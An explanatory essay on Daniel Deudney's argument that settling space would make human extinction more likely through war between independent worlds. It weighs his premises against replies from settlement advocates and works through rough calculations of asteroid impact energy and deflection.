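# Daniel Deudney on war between independent societies in space

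## What Deudney argues and the terms he uses

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, argues that settling other planets and asteroids would make human extinction more likely. Advocates of settlement usually argue that it would allow humanity to survive a catastrophe that ruined the Earth. Deudney objects that the settlements would in time become independent powers with both the means and reasons to destroy one another and the Earth. In *Dark Skies*, Deudney (2020) uses the term "astrocide" for human extinction caused by large-scale expansion into space.

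Deudney teaches at Johns Hopkins University. He previously worked on energy policy in the US Senate and wrote about space weapons for the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he asked how powers can avoid destroying each other without submitting to a tyranny that keeps the peace. *Dark Skies* extends that question to the solar system.

### Geography, technology and restraint

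Deudney uses "geopolitics" to mean the study of how technologies and geographies together shape politics, a definition he gave in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016). In ordinary speech, the word means the rivalry of great powers over territory. In any setting, he mostly wants to know how badly and how fast the powers can hurt each other. For example, an ocean protects a country until somebody builds ships that can cross it, and it gives the country only half an hour's warning of a ballistic missile.

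The other half of the method concerns institutions. More room and stronger machines are neither good nor bad in themselves, on this view. They are safe if restraining institutions grow to match them and dangerous if not. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, quotes the passage of the book that lays this down, along with Deudney's warning that nothing guarantees people will build the institutions in time. (Ian Crawford is a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London who favours settlement, and is probably Deudney's most careful critic.)

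Several of Deudney's terms have everyday meanings that can mislead. In international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above independent powers, not disorder. India and Pakistan can trade, sign treaties and keep them for years, but they are still in anarchy because no court or police force has the power to compel both.

*Violence interdependence* is how far powers can seriously harm each other. In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, a 2013 interview, Deudney grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. It was absent between the Aztecs and the Spanish before ocean sailing, and intense between the United States and the Soviet Union once both had nuclear missiles. He thinks anarchy is often nasty but tolerable where violence interdependence is weak or strong. Where it is intense, he thinks anarchy is incompatible with security, and the powers need some real government over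 them.

Much of the case against settlement depends on that rule, which is more theoretical than measured. Rival nuclear states have lived in anarchy since 1949 without destroying each other. Deudney would answer that surviving by luck doesn't make them secure, but he also concedes to Theory Talks that nobody has good grounds for saying how likely nuclear use is.

*Restraints* are the treaties, institutions and habits that limit what powers do with dangerous technology. Deudney's example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Scientists had discovered that fallout from nuclear tests concentrates in living things, and mothers learned that their children's teeth were becoming radioactive. The public pressure that followed helped produce a ban on testing in the atmosphere, the ocean and space.

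Deudney uses *hierarchical government* to mean rule by concentrated power without effective checks, as in North Korea. *Republican government* has such checks, through democratic control and through offices or levels of government that can block one another, as under the US Constitution. Crawford found the term "hierarchical" puzzling, since every government is hierarchical to some extent, so it helps to read it as close to "despotic".

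Deudney extends the republican idea to relations between powers, which can bind each other by mutual restraint without a single ruler. States have traditionally sought safety by concentrating and mobilising force instead. He thinks this worked while weapons were scarce and slow, but that once weapons are plentiful and fast, the same preparations endanger the states themselves, and safety comes from standing down weapons and slowing them.

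### The insurance argument

Deudney opposes the view known by the slogan that all our eggs are in one basket. According to this view, anything that ruins Earth can end humanity because we all live here, but a second self-sustaining population elsewhere would survive.

The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to Deudney from the advocates' side, lists five such dangers: a major asteroid impact, a supervolcano eruption, nuclear war, a pandemic, and a technology that runs out of control. Some of them could come within years or decades. Any of the five would still be horrendous, but an advanced society living off the Earth could offer refuge and, in most cases, later repopulate the planet with people and any other species it had kept. Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, adds gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from deep space that could strip away the Earth's ozone layer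 with little warning. A heavily shielded habitat wouldn't depend on an ozone layer for protection, and its inhabitants could come back and help repair the damage. Roy is a retired engineer with a long-standing interest in terraforming, the remaking of planets to suit life from Earth.

A simple calculation (an illustration, not taken from either side) shows the appeal of having several self-sufficient worlds. Suppose each world has a probability $p$ of being destroyed over some period, and the risks are independent. The probability of losing all $n$ worlds is then $p^n$. If $p$ is one in ten, the chance of extinction is one in ten with a single world and one in a thousand with three.

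The calculation holds only if the worlds fail independently and founding new ones does not change $p$. Deudney in effect denies both conditions. In his view, a war can strike several worlds at once, and settlement creates the societies that would fight it.

This does not yet show that settling space would create more risk than it removes. The Space Review criticises *Dark Skies* for never comparing a future with settlements to one without them. The criticism is fair, because advocates claimed from the start that humanity would be safer with settlements than without them. But Crawford, himself an advocate, suspects in a 2022 review of *Dark Skies* that Deudney is right about the balance of risks if anarchy in space cannot be curbed.

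### Which activities in space he opposes

In Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, Deudney uses "space expansionism" to mean the whole body of thought that says humans can and should go into space and will benefit greatly from it. He divides it into three programmes and judges them separately.

*Military expansionism* puts weapons in space or sends them through it. Deudney includes ballistic missiles because they spend most of their flight above the atmosphere, and he wants much less military expansionism overall. *Habitat expansionism* is the programme of settling other worlds, mining moons and asteroids, and building large structures in space. Deudney's argument about war between worlds is directed against this programme. The remaining programme uses space to protect the Earth, and includes satellites that check compliance with arms and environmental treaties, defence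 against asteroids, and scientific research. Deudney supports most of it and would expand much of it.

Deudney supports some activities in space, with conditions. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he would bar any single state or company from developing the means of *asteroid deflection* (changing an asteroid's orbit) and leave the job to an international body. He also prefers probes and satellites to astronauts for most science, but supports joint work on the International Space Station. Milligan (2024) classes the book as "space skepticism", but Deudney's scepticism is about living and fighting in space. Perkovich (2022) quotes his term for the alternative, an "Earth-centered pro-space agenda".

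### From a lecture to a book

Deudney has written about space since the early 1980s, but war between independent worlds became central to his argument only gradually. In 2013 he lectured at Brown University on the errors and dangers of space expansionism. According to The Brown Daily Herald, the lecture focused on existing nations, which would compete for control of orbit and might use a system for deflecting asteroids to inflict catastrophe on each other. Much of the rest concerned cost (then about $10,000 to launch a pound), debris and missiles. Later that year he told Theory Talks that large-scale movement off the planet could endanger the species, but he did not explain how.

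In the 2016 interview, Deudney describes a settled solar system as a "solar archipelago" of separate worlds, with Earth as one island among them. He says the civil technologies needed to spread people so widely would have far more potential for violence than nuclear weapons. He argues that anyone who expects anarchy among worlds to be peaceful has to explain why it would differ from anarchy on Earth. He also compares cheaper access to space with cheaper uranium enrichment, because he sees both as progress towards something nobody should want.

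The 2020 book develops this into a system, with twelve general propositions about geopolitics that Deudney then applies to space. Its tenth chapter lists six dangers of settlement: "malefic geopolitics" (a setting whose geography and technology push its powers towards war), "natural threat amplification" (above all, the use of asteroids as weapons), "restraint reversal" (the loosening of treaties on dangerous technology), "hierarchy enablement" (pressure towards despotic government on Earth), "alien generation" (the branching of humanity into several species) and "monster multiplication" (a growing number of dangers that nobody has foreseen or could foresee).

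Malefic geopolitics is Deudney's term for the danger of war between worlds. Asteroids would serve as weapons in such a war, and because humanity would have branched into different species, the enemies would have little sympathy for each other. Restraint reversal and hierarchy enablement are largely effects that Deudney expects the threat of war to have on Earth. Monster multiplication is mostly unrelated to such a war.

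According to The Space Review, Deudney also grades the dangers, classing war and asteroid attack as "catastrophic" and only alien generation and monster multiplication as "existential". On that scale, a war between worlds need not kill everyone, and extinction seems most likely when some of the combatants are no longer human.

### The premises, and the advice

Taken apart, the argument about war between worlds rests on six premises:

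1. **Independence.** Settlements that survive and grow will come to govern themselves and will be able to do without the Earth.
2. **Anarchy.** No authority will stand above them all.
3. **Divergence.** They will grow unlike one another, first in culture and politics and eventually in biology.
4. **Destructive reach.** They will command energies greater than those of nuclear weapons and will be able to use them against other worlds.
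5. **War.** Powers in that position will sooner or later fight, on a scale that threatens human survival.
6. **Failure of government.** No common government will prevent this, either because none will form or because any that could hold the worlds together would be hierarchical.

Anarchy and destructive reach together reproduce the condition that *Bounding Power* calls incompatible with security, so anyone who accepts that book's rule needs little more to conclude that the settled worlds would be unsafe. Divergence makes war more likely and more merciless, but Deudney would still have a serious argument even if he dropped much of that premise. He does need the premise that government over the worlds would fail, because if a republican union of worlds is workable, the anarchy is avoidable and his argument becomes advice to found the union before the colonies.

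Deudney advises humanity to "relinquish" habitat expansionism. He defines relinquishment as completely forgoing a technology or activity, so this reads like a permanent ban. Crawford points out that such a ban would confine humanity to the Earth until something killed it off. In a message of 28 April 2022, Deudney replied that he had not meant a permanent ban. He referred Crawford to page 364 of the book, where he grants that in the very long term humanity "must leave the Earth to survive" and asks it to postpone expansion for "at least the next several centuries".

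Deudney therefore advises waiting, both for a minimum period and until a political condition is met. Law & Liberty quotes the book's conclusion that expansion will remain a dangerous diversion until humanity has regulated nuclear weapons effectively and stopped wrecking the systems that keep the planet habitable.

A five-century delay would barely reduce the time humanity has to prepare for the death of the Sun. Boston Review reports Deudney's remark that we have a few hundred million years to do so, and five centuries is less than two millionths of three hundred million years. But any of the nearer dangers on the advocates' list could arrive during the wait. Crawford worries that humanity may now have an opportunity to gain a foothold in the solar system and could miss it by waiting. He does not say what would end that opportunity. Nuclear war is an obvious candidate, and preventing it is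 one of Deudney's high priorities for the meantime.

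## Why settlements would become independent, unlike each other and ungoverned as a whole

### Independence

A settlement insures humanity against the loss of the Earth only if it can survive without the Earth. A Martian town that imported its microchips and medicines might last only a few years after the Earth was ruined. To last longer, it would need its own farms, factories and hospitals, and enough people to run them. But a society with all of that could also ignore orders from Earth, because the easiest way to coerce a distant outpost, threatening to stop its supplies, would no longer work.

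*Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (Skran, 2024) reproduces Deudney's propositions about the politics of a settled solar system in order to rebut them. In one, Deudney writes, "Colonies large enough to provide catastrophic risk insurance are likely to be politically independent." He adds that broken-up terrain, long distances and very different circumstances will reinforce the effect. This is awkward for advocates of settlement, because a colony that obeys the Earth in order to survive provides no insurance, so the insurance argument needs the independence that Deudney fears.

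Skran, who writes for the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement, accepts much of this. He expects large settlements to become independent in time. He also thinks humanity's chances of survival will improve substantially only when a truly self-sustaining civilisation has spread over the inner solar system, centuries after the first settlements. But he argues that because resources are unevenly spread, the settlements will need to trade with each other and the Earth for a very long time, which makes war less practical. Roy adds that settlements will probably have to renew their living systems periodically with plants, animals and microbes from Earth.

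Such ties would give settlers a reason to keep the Earth intact, but if the ties were vital, the settlements would die soon after the Earth did. Advocates could instead aim for settlements with, say, fifty years of reserves. Their settlers would still want the Earth to survive, and would have time to help restore it after a disaster. That seems a sensible goal, but it doesn't answer Deudney's argument, because the same settlements could withstand a fifty-year embargo.

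A settlement that is able to govern itself may also not want to. California could manage as an independent country but stays in the United States. Deudney says only that independence is "likely", and his case for it depends on distance and difference as well as self-sufficiency.

### Anarchy

Before the last five centuries of globalisation, humanity lived on what Deudney calls "archipelago Earth". The peoples of the Americas, Australia and Eurasia lived largely apart, and most knew nothing of the others. Deudney thinks that spreading across the solar system would recreate something like this separation, and that "Island Earth" would be at a disadvantage.

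McCluskey (2023), in a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, compares the debate over settling space to an imagined debate, when humans lived only in Africa, over whether to settle Eurasia. The emigrants' descendants grew different from those who stayed and eventually became powerful enough to push central Africa around. McCluskey supports settling space and rejects most of Deudney's conclusions, but understands why Deudney would find this precedent worrying.

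The societies of the old archipelago were separate, and the most distant ones, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, could not harm each other because they could not yet reach each other. The worlds of a settled solar system, by contrast, would be in touch from the start. Crawford notes that a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. Deudney's comparison therefore explains why the worlds might develop separately, but he needs a further argument, about weapons, to show that they would be dangerous to each other.

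Unlike islands, planets also move relative to each other. Al Globus, another National Space Society author, points out in The Space Review that France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between the Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 401 million kilometres. Globus complains that Deudney, who developed his theory on a sphere of fixed size, never shows how it should change when neighbours move.

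Deudney expects expansion into space to reproduce old rivalries, while many advocates expect the extra room to relieve them. He argues that each world large enough to serve as insurance is one more power with nobody above it. Because the frontier stays open, new powers keep appearing and cause what he calls "perpetual shifts in power distribution". An agreement that suits ten worlds may not suit fifteen. Skran sees the open frontier as a safety valve, since the losers of a quarrel can leave instead of fighting. Both effects are plausible and can occur together, because people who leave to avoid one conflict may found a power that takes part in the next.

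A common government would by definition end the anarchy. Deudney calls it "necessary for security but nearly impossible to achieve", which he attributes to the extreme differences between the worlds, the distances and the difficulty of surveillance. In a passage that Crawford quotes, he also argues that if humanity cannot overcome anarchy on Earth, "where so many factors are supportive", it is less likely to do so in space.

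Skran thinks Deudney is wrong to imagine settlers spreading out in anarchy before anyone tries to restrain them, because restraints could grow along with the settlements. Each new settlement would have to accept a short list of bans, which Skran calls the "Solar Accords", before it was founded. This would probably help in the early decades. But founders can enforce such a promise most easily while the colony still needs them, and the insurance argument requires colonies to eventually stop needing their founders.

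### Whether spreading out multiplies the danger or dilutes it

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper on searching for alien civilisations, contains a short argument that a species dilutes the threats to its existence as it expands. It can keep expanding as long as it launches successful colony ships more often than catastrophes strike. Reaching even one nearby star would rule out extinction by interplanetary war.

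*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same journey, that a civilisation leaving a dying sun would have reason to move all at once. Settlers at another star would drift away from the home civilisation in ideology and technology, and the risk of conflict would rise with time and with the number of separate groups. Neither argument includes an estimate of how likely such a war is. They differ because the first treats a catastrophe as something that happens to one place, while the second allows for one place inflicting it on another.

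A rough calculation, which comes from neither Deudney nor his critics, shows what each side needs. If there are $n$ independent powers, they form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could go to war. Five powers form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. Suppose every pair has the same probability $q$ of a ruinous war in a given century. The expected number of such wars is then

$$q \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $q$ at 1%, five powers can expect 0.1 wars per century and twenty can expect 1.9. For twenty powers to expect no more wars than five do at 1%, $q$ would have to fall to about 0.05%, a nineteenth as high. Total risk falls only if the risk per pair falls faster than the number of pairs grows.

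Whether expansion multiplies or dilutes the danger of war depends largely on how far weapons reach. If each of twenty worlds can fight only its four nearest neighbours, there are 40 pairs that could fight, instead of the 190 there would be if weapons had unlimited reach. Each world then has four possible enemies rather than nineteen, the same number it would have in a group of five. More wars also wouldn't necessarily make extinction more likely, because a war between two of the twenty worlds would leave eighteen others unless it spread.

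The risk per pair can also be low for political reasons. Britain began to settle North America in about 1600 and Australia later, and one of the resulting countries became stronger than Britain itself. Yet McCluskey counts only about 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies in four centuries. (British settlement was terrible for many of the people already living in those places, but McCluskey sees no counterpart to them in space.) The British record is decent evidence that founding new powers need not lead to constant war, but it is weaker evidence about settlements in space if Deudney is right that they would grow apart much further than Britain and Canada did.

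### Divergence

Skran also reproduces the proposition that "differences of circumstances will make units very different", where "units" is political scientists' term for the independent powers in a system. The differences would begin with daily life. Gravity on Mars is a little over a third of Earth's, while the builders of a rotating habitat can choose its gravity by setting the spin. Law & Liberty treats cultural differences arising from such environments as a central part of what Deudney means by malefic geopolitics.

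Institutions would differ too. In a sealed habitat people depend on machines for air, so whoever controls the machines has great power. Deudney expects settlements to be despotic and compares them to ships, which "are never governed as democracies". McCluskey counters that eighteenth-century pirate ships were democratic. Skran expects a mixture, with strict rule by a captain and crew while settlements are fragile, then perhaps collectives modelled on the Israeli kibbutz, and companies in which shares carry votes.

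Skran nevertheless doubts there would be much variety. He sees three main settings (the Earth, Mars and free-floating habitats) and expects the habitats to resemble one another more than towns and countries on Earth do. He may be right about gravity and air, but his view is hard to reconcile with his own list of governments. McCluskey notes that some of the thinking behind settlement is about trying out new political systems. People who leave the Earth for that purpose will differ from their neighbours even if they live in identical habitats.

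Over longer periods, Deudney expects *species radiation*, the branching of humanity into several species, which he says could be "directed or undirected". The undirected kind is ordinary evolution. Boston Review gives the standard example of the Galápagos Islands, where isolated populations developed into separate species. In the directed kind, engineers deliberately change genes, for instance to make settlers more resistant to radiation, and the process could take generations instead of ages. Deudney said in a 2016 interview that space expansionists widely expect and celebrate this branching.

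One of Deudney's fears, according to Boston Review's account of his argument, is that the sense of sameness that helps people respect and tolerate each other would fade, and that people on each world would be tempted to see those on other worlds as subhuman. Diplomacy would still be possible, but there would be less mutual respect and tolerance to support it.

Deudney worries more specifically about biological weapons. Attackers are deterred from releasing a germ that kills all humans because they might die of it too, but that deterrent disappears once the enemy belongs to a different species. McCluskey doesn't think the possibility is new, given what smallpox did to the peoples of the Americas, and argues that the danger depends more on how fast defences develop than on how far the combatants have diverged. But smallpox also killed Europeans, and a germ that could not infect the attacker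 at all would remove a restraint that still exists.

Globus objects that speciation takes a very long time, and that nobody can predict politics that far ahead. This objection seems decisive against undirected radiation. People reached Australia tens of thousands of years ago and lived there in near isolation, but they remained the same species as everyone else. A danger that would take even longer to develop should hardly affect decisions in the next few centuries.

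Genetic engineering could be much faster, but Globus expects its problems to arise on Earth well before large-scale settlement. Roy agrees, arguing that the advantages are too great for everyone to forgo and that restricting settlement would therefore not prevent the problems. They are probably right that the technology will come from Earth, but its political result could be different in space. On Earth, altered and unaltered people could live in the same cities and have children together, whereas the distance between worlds could separate them into different nations.

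Skran answers that if genetically altered people live both on Earth and in space, quarrels between Earth and space will not follow genetic lines. He thinks the greatest danger may be that governments on Earth suppress genetic alteration so harshly that people who want it leave. If so, the bans Deudney favours would help divide humanity into the separate kinds he fears.

It is also unclear how much hostility would follow from differences between settlements. McCluskey observes that humans cooperate well with cats, while nearly identical political factions can hate each other. The comparison with cats is limited because they are not armed powers, but civil wars support the point about factions. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Milligan (2024) is more broadly sceptical, as he is less convinced than Deudney that anyone can predict how such a complex process will end. He allows that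 the possible harm may still outweigh any prospect of a good outcome.

### Bans on dangerous technology

Divergence and distance together produce what Deudney calls "restraint reversal". A ban on a dangerous technology works when outsiders can detect and punish breaches. Inspectors might need months to reach a distant settlement, and a self-sufficient society would have little to fear from sanctions. Some settlers would also have strong motives to break the ban. Skran acknowledges that some libertarian advocates want to settle space to escape limits on technology, and that Deudney is probably right to expect settlers in harsh conditions to use whatever makes life easier.

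A ban on altering humans, as Roy points out, could fail even if the Earth and most settlements kept it, because one isolated settlement would be enough to create something alien and perhaps hostile. The problem gets worse as settlements multiply. If each of 100 settlements had a 99% chance of keeping a ban, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them kept it would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. (These figures are only illustrative.)

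A breach on one world endangers the others only if what it produces can reach them. Globus argues that the vacuum between settlements would be a formidable barrier, and that researchers could do their riskiest work in isolated stations that others could destroy if something went wrong. This isolation offers real protection against an accident, such as an escaped germ, but less against a weapon sent deliberately.

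According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022), Deudney thinks settlement would increase the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) because the Earth could not stop distant colonies from building hostile systems. Skran replies that a rogue AI would threaten settlers as much as anyone, so every settlement would share an interest in preventing one. He imagines a "Solar Patrol", with crews from the Earth and the settlements, to enforce limits on AI. He also expects that no settlement will be truly independent for several centuries, and that by then humanity will have either brought AI under control or succumbed to it.

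Skran's point about timing is a good one for AI, though later inventions could raise the same problem. His appeal to common interest works best for disasters that everyone recognises, and less well when each settlement believes its own version of a technology is safe. A patrol that could search every world and punish offenders would be a partial government over them, so Skran's proposal depends on the worlds creating something Deudney thinks is nearly impossible.

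Globus concedes that more groups developing new technologies would probably create more unforeseen dangers. He adds that people could have said the same about flint arrowheads.

### Whether replacement by descendants would be extinction

Deudney also objects to species radiation for a reason that doesn't depend on war. He thinks humanity would end if its descendants replaced us, even if they flourished. Boston Review quotes him as saying that expansion may help life survive but is "an expensive suicide cult" for humans.

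Fenwick considers this one of the weakest parts of the book. He says Deudney compares the change to extinction but hardly considers that very different descendants could have lives well worth living, in a future we might be glad to create. McCluskey is tempted to call Deudney a xenophobe, but admits that their disagreement is largely about values. McCluskey also admits that people with an even broader idea of who counts as a person could make the same complaint about McCluskey.

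How the replacement happens matters. If altered settlers killed the remaining humans, almost anyone would consider it a catastrophe. But if parents chose modest changes for their children over many generations, and nobody died as a result, *Homo sapiens* might eventually disappear without any generation suffering a disaster. Our ancestors belonged to earlier species, and few people regard that change as a tragedy. Gradual replacement could also happen on Earth, so avoiding settlement would not rule it out.

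Deudney's reply is that advocates make an "ascensionist assumption", the belief that humanity's successors will be significantly better than humans. Evolution does not guarantee this, as Boston Review notes, and engineers could make mistakes or have bad aims. Fenwick's objection shows that a future without *Homo sapiens* could be good, but not that it probably would be.

Fenwick still seems right that having different descendants is not in itself a loss comparable to extinction. This affects how to read Deudney's larger forecast, which Milligan quotes, that expansion is likely to bring "the eventual extinction of humanity". If extinction includes peaceful replacement, the forecast is much easier to defend and much less alarming. As a claim about people dying, it depends on worlds being able to destroy one another.

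## Asteroids and other large energies as weapons

### Industrial tools that double as weapons

Deudney thinks that people who could settle the solar system could also send destruction across it, so the tens of millions of kilometres between the Earth and Mars might not protect them from each other. He measures separation by *effective distance*, the time needed to travel between two places. The settlers would need machinery capable of such destruction for their ordinary work.

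One of the propositions Skran reproduces is that "civil-military distinctiveness" would be low in space, because moving asteroids would be a standard industrial technique. Roy finds the same worry in Deudney's treatment of terraforming, since people who could bring a dead planet to life could presumably also sterilise a living one. Roy extends it to fusion engines and heavy space freighters. If Deudney is right, arms control would be much harder in space than on Earth, because no settlement would agree to give up its freighters, whereas missiles have few peaceful uses and inspectors can count them.

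Skran and Globus both doubt that miners would move asteroids. They expect a factory to travel to the asteroid and ship out only refined products, in which case miners would get no practice aiming large bodies. Their objection weakens Deudney's main example, but Globus concedes that if an industry routinely deflected asteroids, aiming them would someday be practical. He also insists that humanity must learn to deflect asteroids for its own protection, so somebody will have the basic technology even if miners don't want it.

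Blurring civil and military activity also makes accidents harder to interpret. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 24*, a Russian politician blamed American weapons tests after a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013. Nobody was moving asteroids then, but if companies did so every week, a natural impact or an industrial mistake would look much more like an attack.

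### From Cole and Cox to *Dark Skies*

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a 2024 report by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, traces the idea of asteroid weapons to the early 1960s. The American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole set it out with Donald Cox in *Islands in Space* (1964), which Deudney discusses in detail. During the Cold War the idea was sometimes called "Ivan's Hammer".

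The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea widely known in the 1990s. In 1994, Sagan and Steven Ostro published "Dangers of Asteroid Deflection" in *Nature*, and they wrote a longer paper with two other scientists on what they called the deflection dilemma. The dilemma is that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth might also push one towards it. Large natural impacts are very rare, so misuse of the defence could become the greater danger.

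Sagan worried about rival nations and reckless leaders on one planet. Deudney applies the same concern to rival planets, and Founders Pledge quotes his view that bombardment is "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states".

### How much energy an asteroid carries

The kinetic energy of a spherical asteroid with diameter $d$, density $\rho$ and speed $v$ is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{\pi}{12}\,\rho\, d^3 v^2.$$

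A rocky asteroid 300 metres across, with a density of 3,000 kg per cubic metre, has a mass of about 42 million tonnes. If it strikes at 20 km/s, it carries $8.5 \times 10^{18}$ joules, or about 2,000 megatons of TNT. Because energy grows with the cube of the diameter, an asteroid ten times as wide carries a thousand times as much at the same density and speed.

The table sets the results of this formula beside figures that Founders Pledge takes from Deudney's book.

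| Weapon, event or asteroid | Energy (megatons) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest nuclear bomb ever exploded | 50 | Founders Pledge |
| Asteroid 100 m across | 75 | Formula |
| Asteroid 300 m across | 2,000 | Formula |
| All nuclear weapons since 1945 | 13,000 | Founders Pledge |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 75,000 | Formula |
| Impact that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million | Founders Pledge |

One 300-metre asteroid carries forty times the energy of the largest bomb, but only about a sixth of the energy of all nuclear weapons since 1945. An asteroid would need to be about 560 metres across to match that total. Even then, it would probably kill fewer people than the same energy divided among thousands of cities, because the area a blast flattens grows more slowly than its energy.

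Founders Pledge's summary also gives 4 million megatons for "asteroids 100-300m diameter", which is far too much for a single asteroid of that size. On the assumptions above, an asteroid would have to be nearly 4 km across to carry that much energy. The figure makes more sense as a total for the whole class, since nearly 7,000 asteroids of 200 metres each would add up to it, and there are probably that many. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a study for the American research institute RAND, estimates that there are about 900 Earth-crossing asteroids over a kilometre wide and perhaps more than a million over 30 metres. But Founders Pledge does not explain the figure, so it is unclear whether Deudney meant a total.

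The publisher's summary of *Dark Skies* makes a much larger claim, that "planetoid bombs" have destructive potential "millions of times" that of all nuclear weapons. A single asteroid would have to be about 56 km across to carry even one million times the 13,000 megatons in those weapons. Such bodies exist, and the asteroid belt holds far more energy than that. But a 56 km asteroid has more than six million times the mass of a 300-metre one, so changing its speed by the same amount takes more than six million times the push. The same summary calls altering asteroid orbits "readily achievable", which is reasonable for small asteroids (NASA shifted one in 2022) but far too optimistic for one this size.

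The underlying worry remains despite the exaggeration. The dinosaur-killing impact released less than 8,000 times the energy of all nuclear weapons, and on these assumptions a body about 11 km across would release the same amount.

### Missing the Earth and hitting it

Suppose astronomers discover ten years ahead that an asteroid will strike the centre of the Earth's disc. If a spacecraft changes its speed by 2 cm/s, and the asteroid simply drifts sideways at that speed, it moves

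$$0.02\ \text{m/s} \times 3.16 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 6{,}300\ \text{km},$$

or about one Earth radius, which is roughly enough to miss. Real orbits can enlarge or reduce the effect, but the calculation shows why early warning is so valuable. With only one month's warning, the same shift would take a push 120 times as large.

Making an asteroid hit the Earth would be harder than making one miss. An attacker would have to move an asteroid that was going to pass at half the Moon's distance by about thirty Earth radii, whereas deflecting one that was going to hit takes about one. The asteroid would also have to hit the right place, and Preston and colleagues estimate that an error of only 1% in the push could move the point of impact by about 1,000 km. Globus notes that over several years even the pressure of sunlight affects the asteroid's path.

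Early predictions of an asteroid's path can also be badly wrong. Preston and colleagues recall a forecast that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass 28,500 km from the Earth in 2028, which astronomers revised to 865,000 km after more observations. An attacker could track an asteroid much more precisely than that, but so could the defender. The defender only needs to make the asteroid miss, and can push it again if the attacker corrects its course.

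The defender loses the advantage if nobody notices the asteroid in time. Globus expects any sensible defence programme to track every large asteroid near the Earth's orbit, which would expose tampering long before impact. He admits that a spy in the tracking organisation could hide a changed orbit, so he suggests having several independent organisations do the tracking, which seems affordable for a civilisation that can move asteroids.

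Defenders may also become able to defend against an attack that they discover late. In *Multimodal Planetary Defense* (revised June 2025), Lubin (2021) proposes breaking up an asteroid with an array of small, very fast projectiles and letting the atmosphere absorb the energy of the fragments. A system that only shatters asteroids doesn't let its owner aim them, so it partly avoids Sagan's dilemma. But it would do little to protect the Moon or an orbiting habitat, which have no atmosphere around them.

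### The case against asteroids as weapons

Preston and colleagues considered whether a nation on Earth might want asteroids as a substitute for nuclear weapons, and concluded that the idea would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction". At best, months would pass between the decision to use an asteroid and the impact, and an opponent could use that time to force the attacker to give up. The infrastructure would also cost at least ten times as much as developing and producing nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons are even cheaper than nuclear weapons.

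Founders Pledge adds that an asteroid is indiscriminate and works only once. It also destroys whatever the attacker might have hoped to capture. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, about the speed of the fastest known asteroids, one would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. At a more typical 20 km/s, it would take over four months, even in a straight line, and the dispute might have changed completely by then.

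Critics disagree about how often a suitable asteroid would be available. Preston and colleagues think a patient attacker on Earth could routinely find one within a month or two, while Globus says a large asteroid might not come within reach of a particular target for hundreds of years. Their estimates differ mostly because they concern asteroids of different sizes. The asteroids that pass often are tens or hundreds of metres across and could do damage comparable to nuclear weapons. Those that could cause a mass extinction are much rarer and much harder to move, which seriously weakens the argument that asteroids would turn an ordinary war into human extinction.

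Settlements in free space would be harder to hit than planets because they are small and, as Globus points out, could in principle move out of the way.

### What settlement would change

Deudney can reply that these assessments mostly concern a world without settlements. The RAND study's argument from cost assumes that a nation would have to build an enormous space industry to obtain the weapon, but in a settled solar system that industry would already exist for other purposes. Preston and colleagues themselves note that such a project would be hard to conceal except within a large civil space programme, which Deudney expects every advanced settlement to have.

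Settlement also removes a reason for restraint. A nation that struck its neighbour with a large asteroid would suffer from the resulting change in climate, but an attacker on Mars would not.

Deudney argues that Earth would start at a disadvantage because it lies in a deep "gravity well". In a passage that Founders Pledge quotes, he predicts that "a Martian colony would probably achieve military superiority over Terra" long before its population approached Earth's. Mars is nearer the main asteroid belt, and its inhabitants would be good at space technology because they would depend on it almost completely. By the same reasoning, Mars would be at a disadvantage against people who didn't live on a planet.

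Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) describes the Earth's gravity as a weakness because it speeds up whatever falls towards the planet. The effect is modest for fast asteroids. An asteroid that hits the Earth at 20 km/s would have hit Mars at about 17 km/s if it had approached both planets at the same speed, so it hits the Earth with only about a third more energy. An asteroid approaching at 5 km/s, before gravity speeds it up, would hit the Earth with three times as much energy as it would hit Mars.

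Gravity matters more for launching things. Escaping from the Earth's surface takes about five times as much energy per tonne as escaping from the surface of Mars. The Earth could offset much of this disadvantage by building its defences in orbit or on the Moon, and many asteroids already cross its orbit. Deudney's prediction therefore seems plausible for an Earth that neglected space while others developed it. This is awkward for him because he wants the Earth to forgo most of the industry that would help it catch up, so he would have to argue that nobody should settle Mars either.

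Founders Pledge accepts that settlement may increase the danger, but considers asteroid weapons unlikely. It argues that defenders would also improve, that deflecting an asteroid would remain easier than aiming one at a target, and that an asteroid would still be slow and visible. Its other main reason, which is much less reassuring, is that an advanced civilisation would have better weapons.

### If other weapons replace asteroids

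Globus argues that asteroids are poor weapons and that this undermines several of the other dangers Deudney describes, including war. But part of Globus's case is that nuclear weapons are easier to hide and steer, and can also ruin a whole planet by causing a nuclear winter. That refutes Deudney's choice of weapon but leaves the Earth just as vulnerable. Deudney's argument requires only that the worlds could destroy each other by some means.

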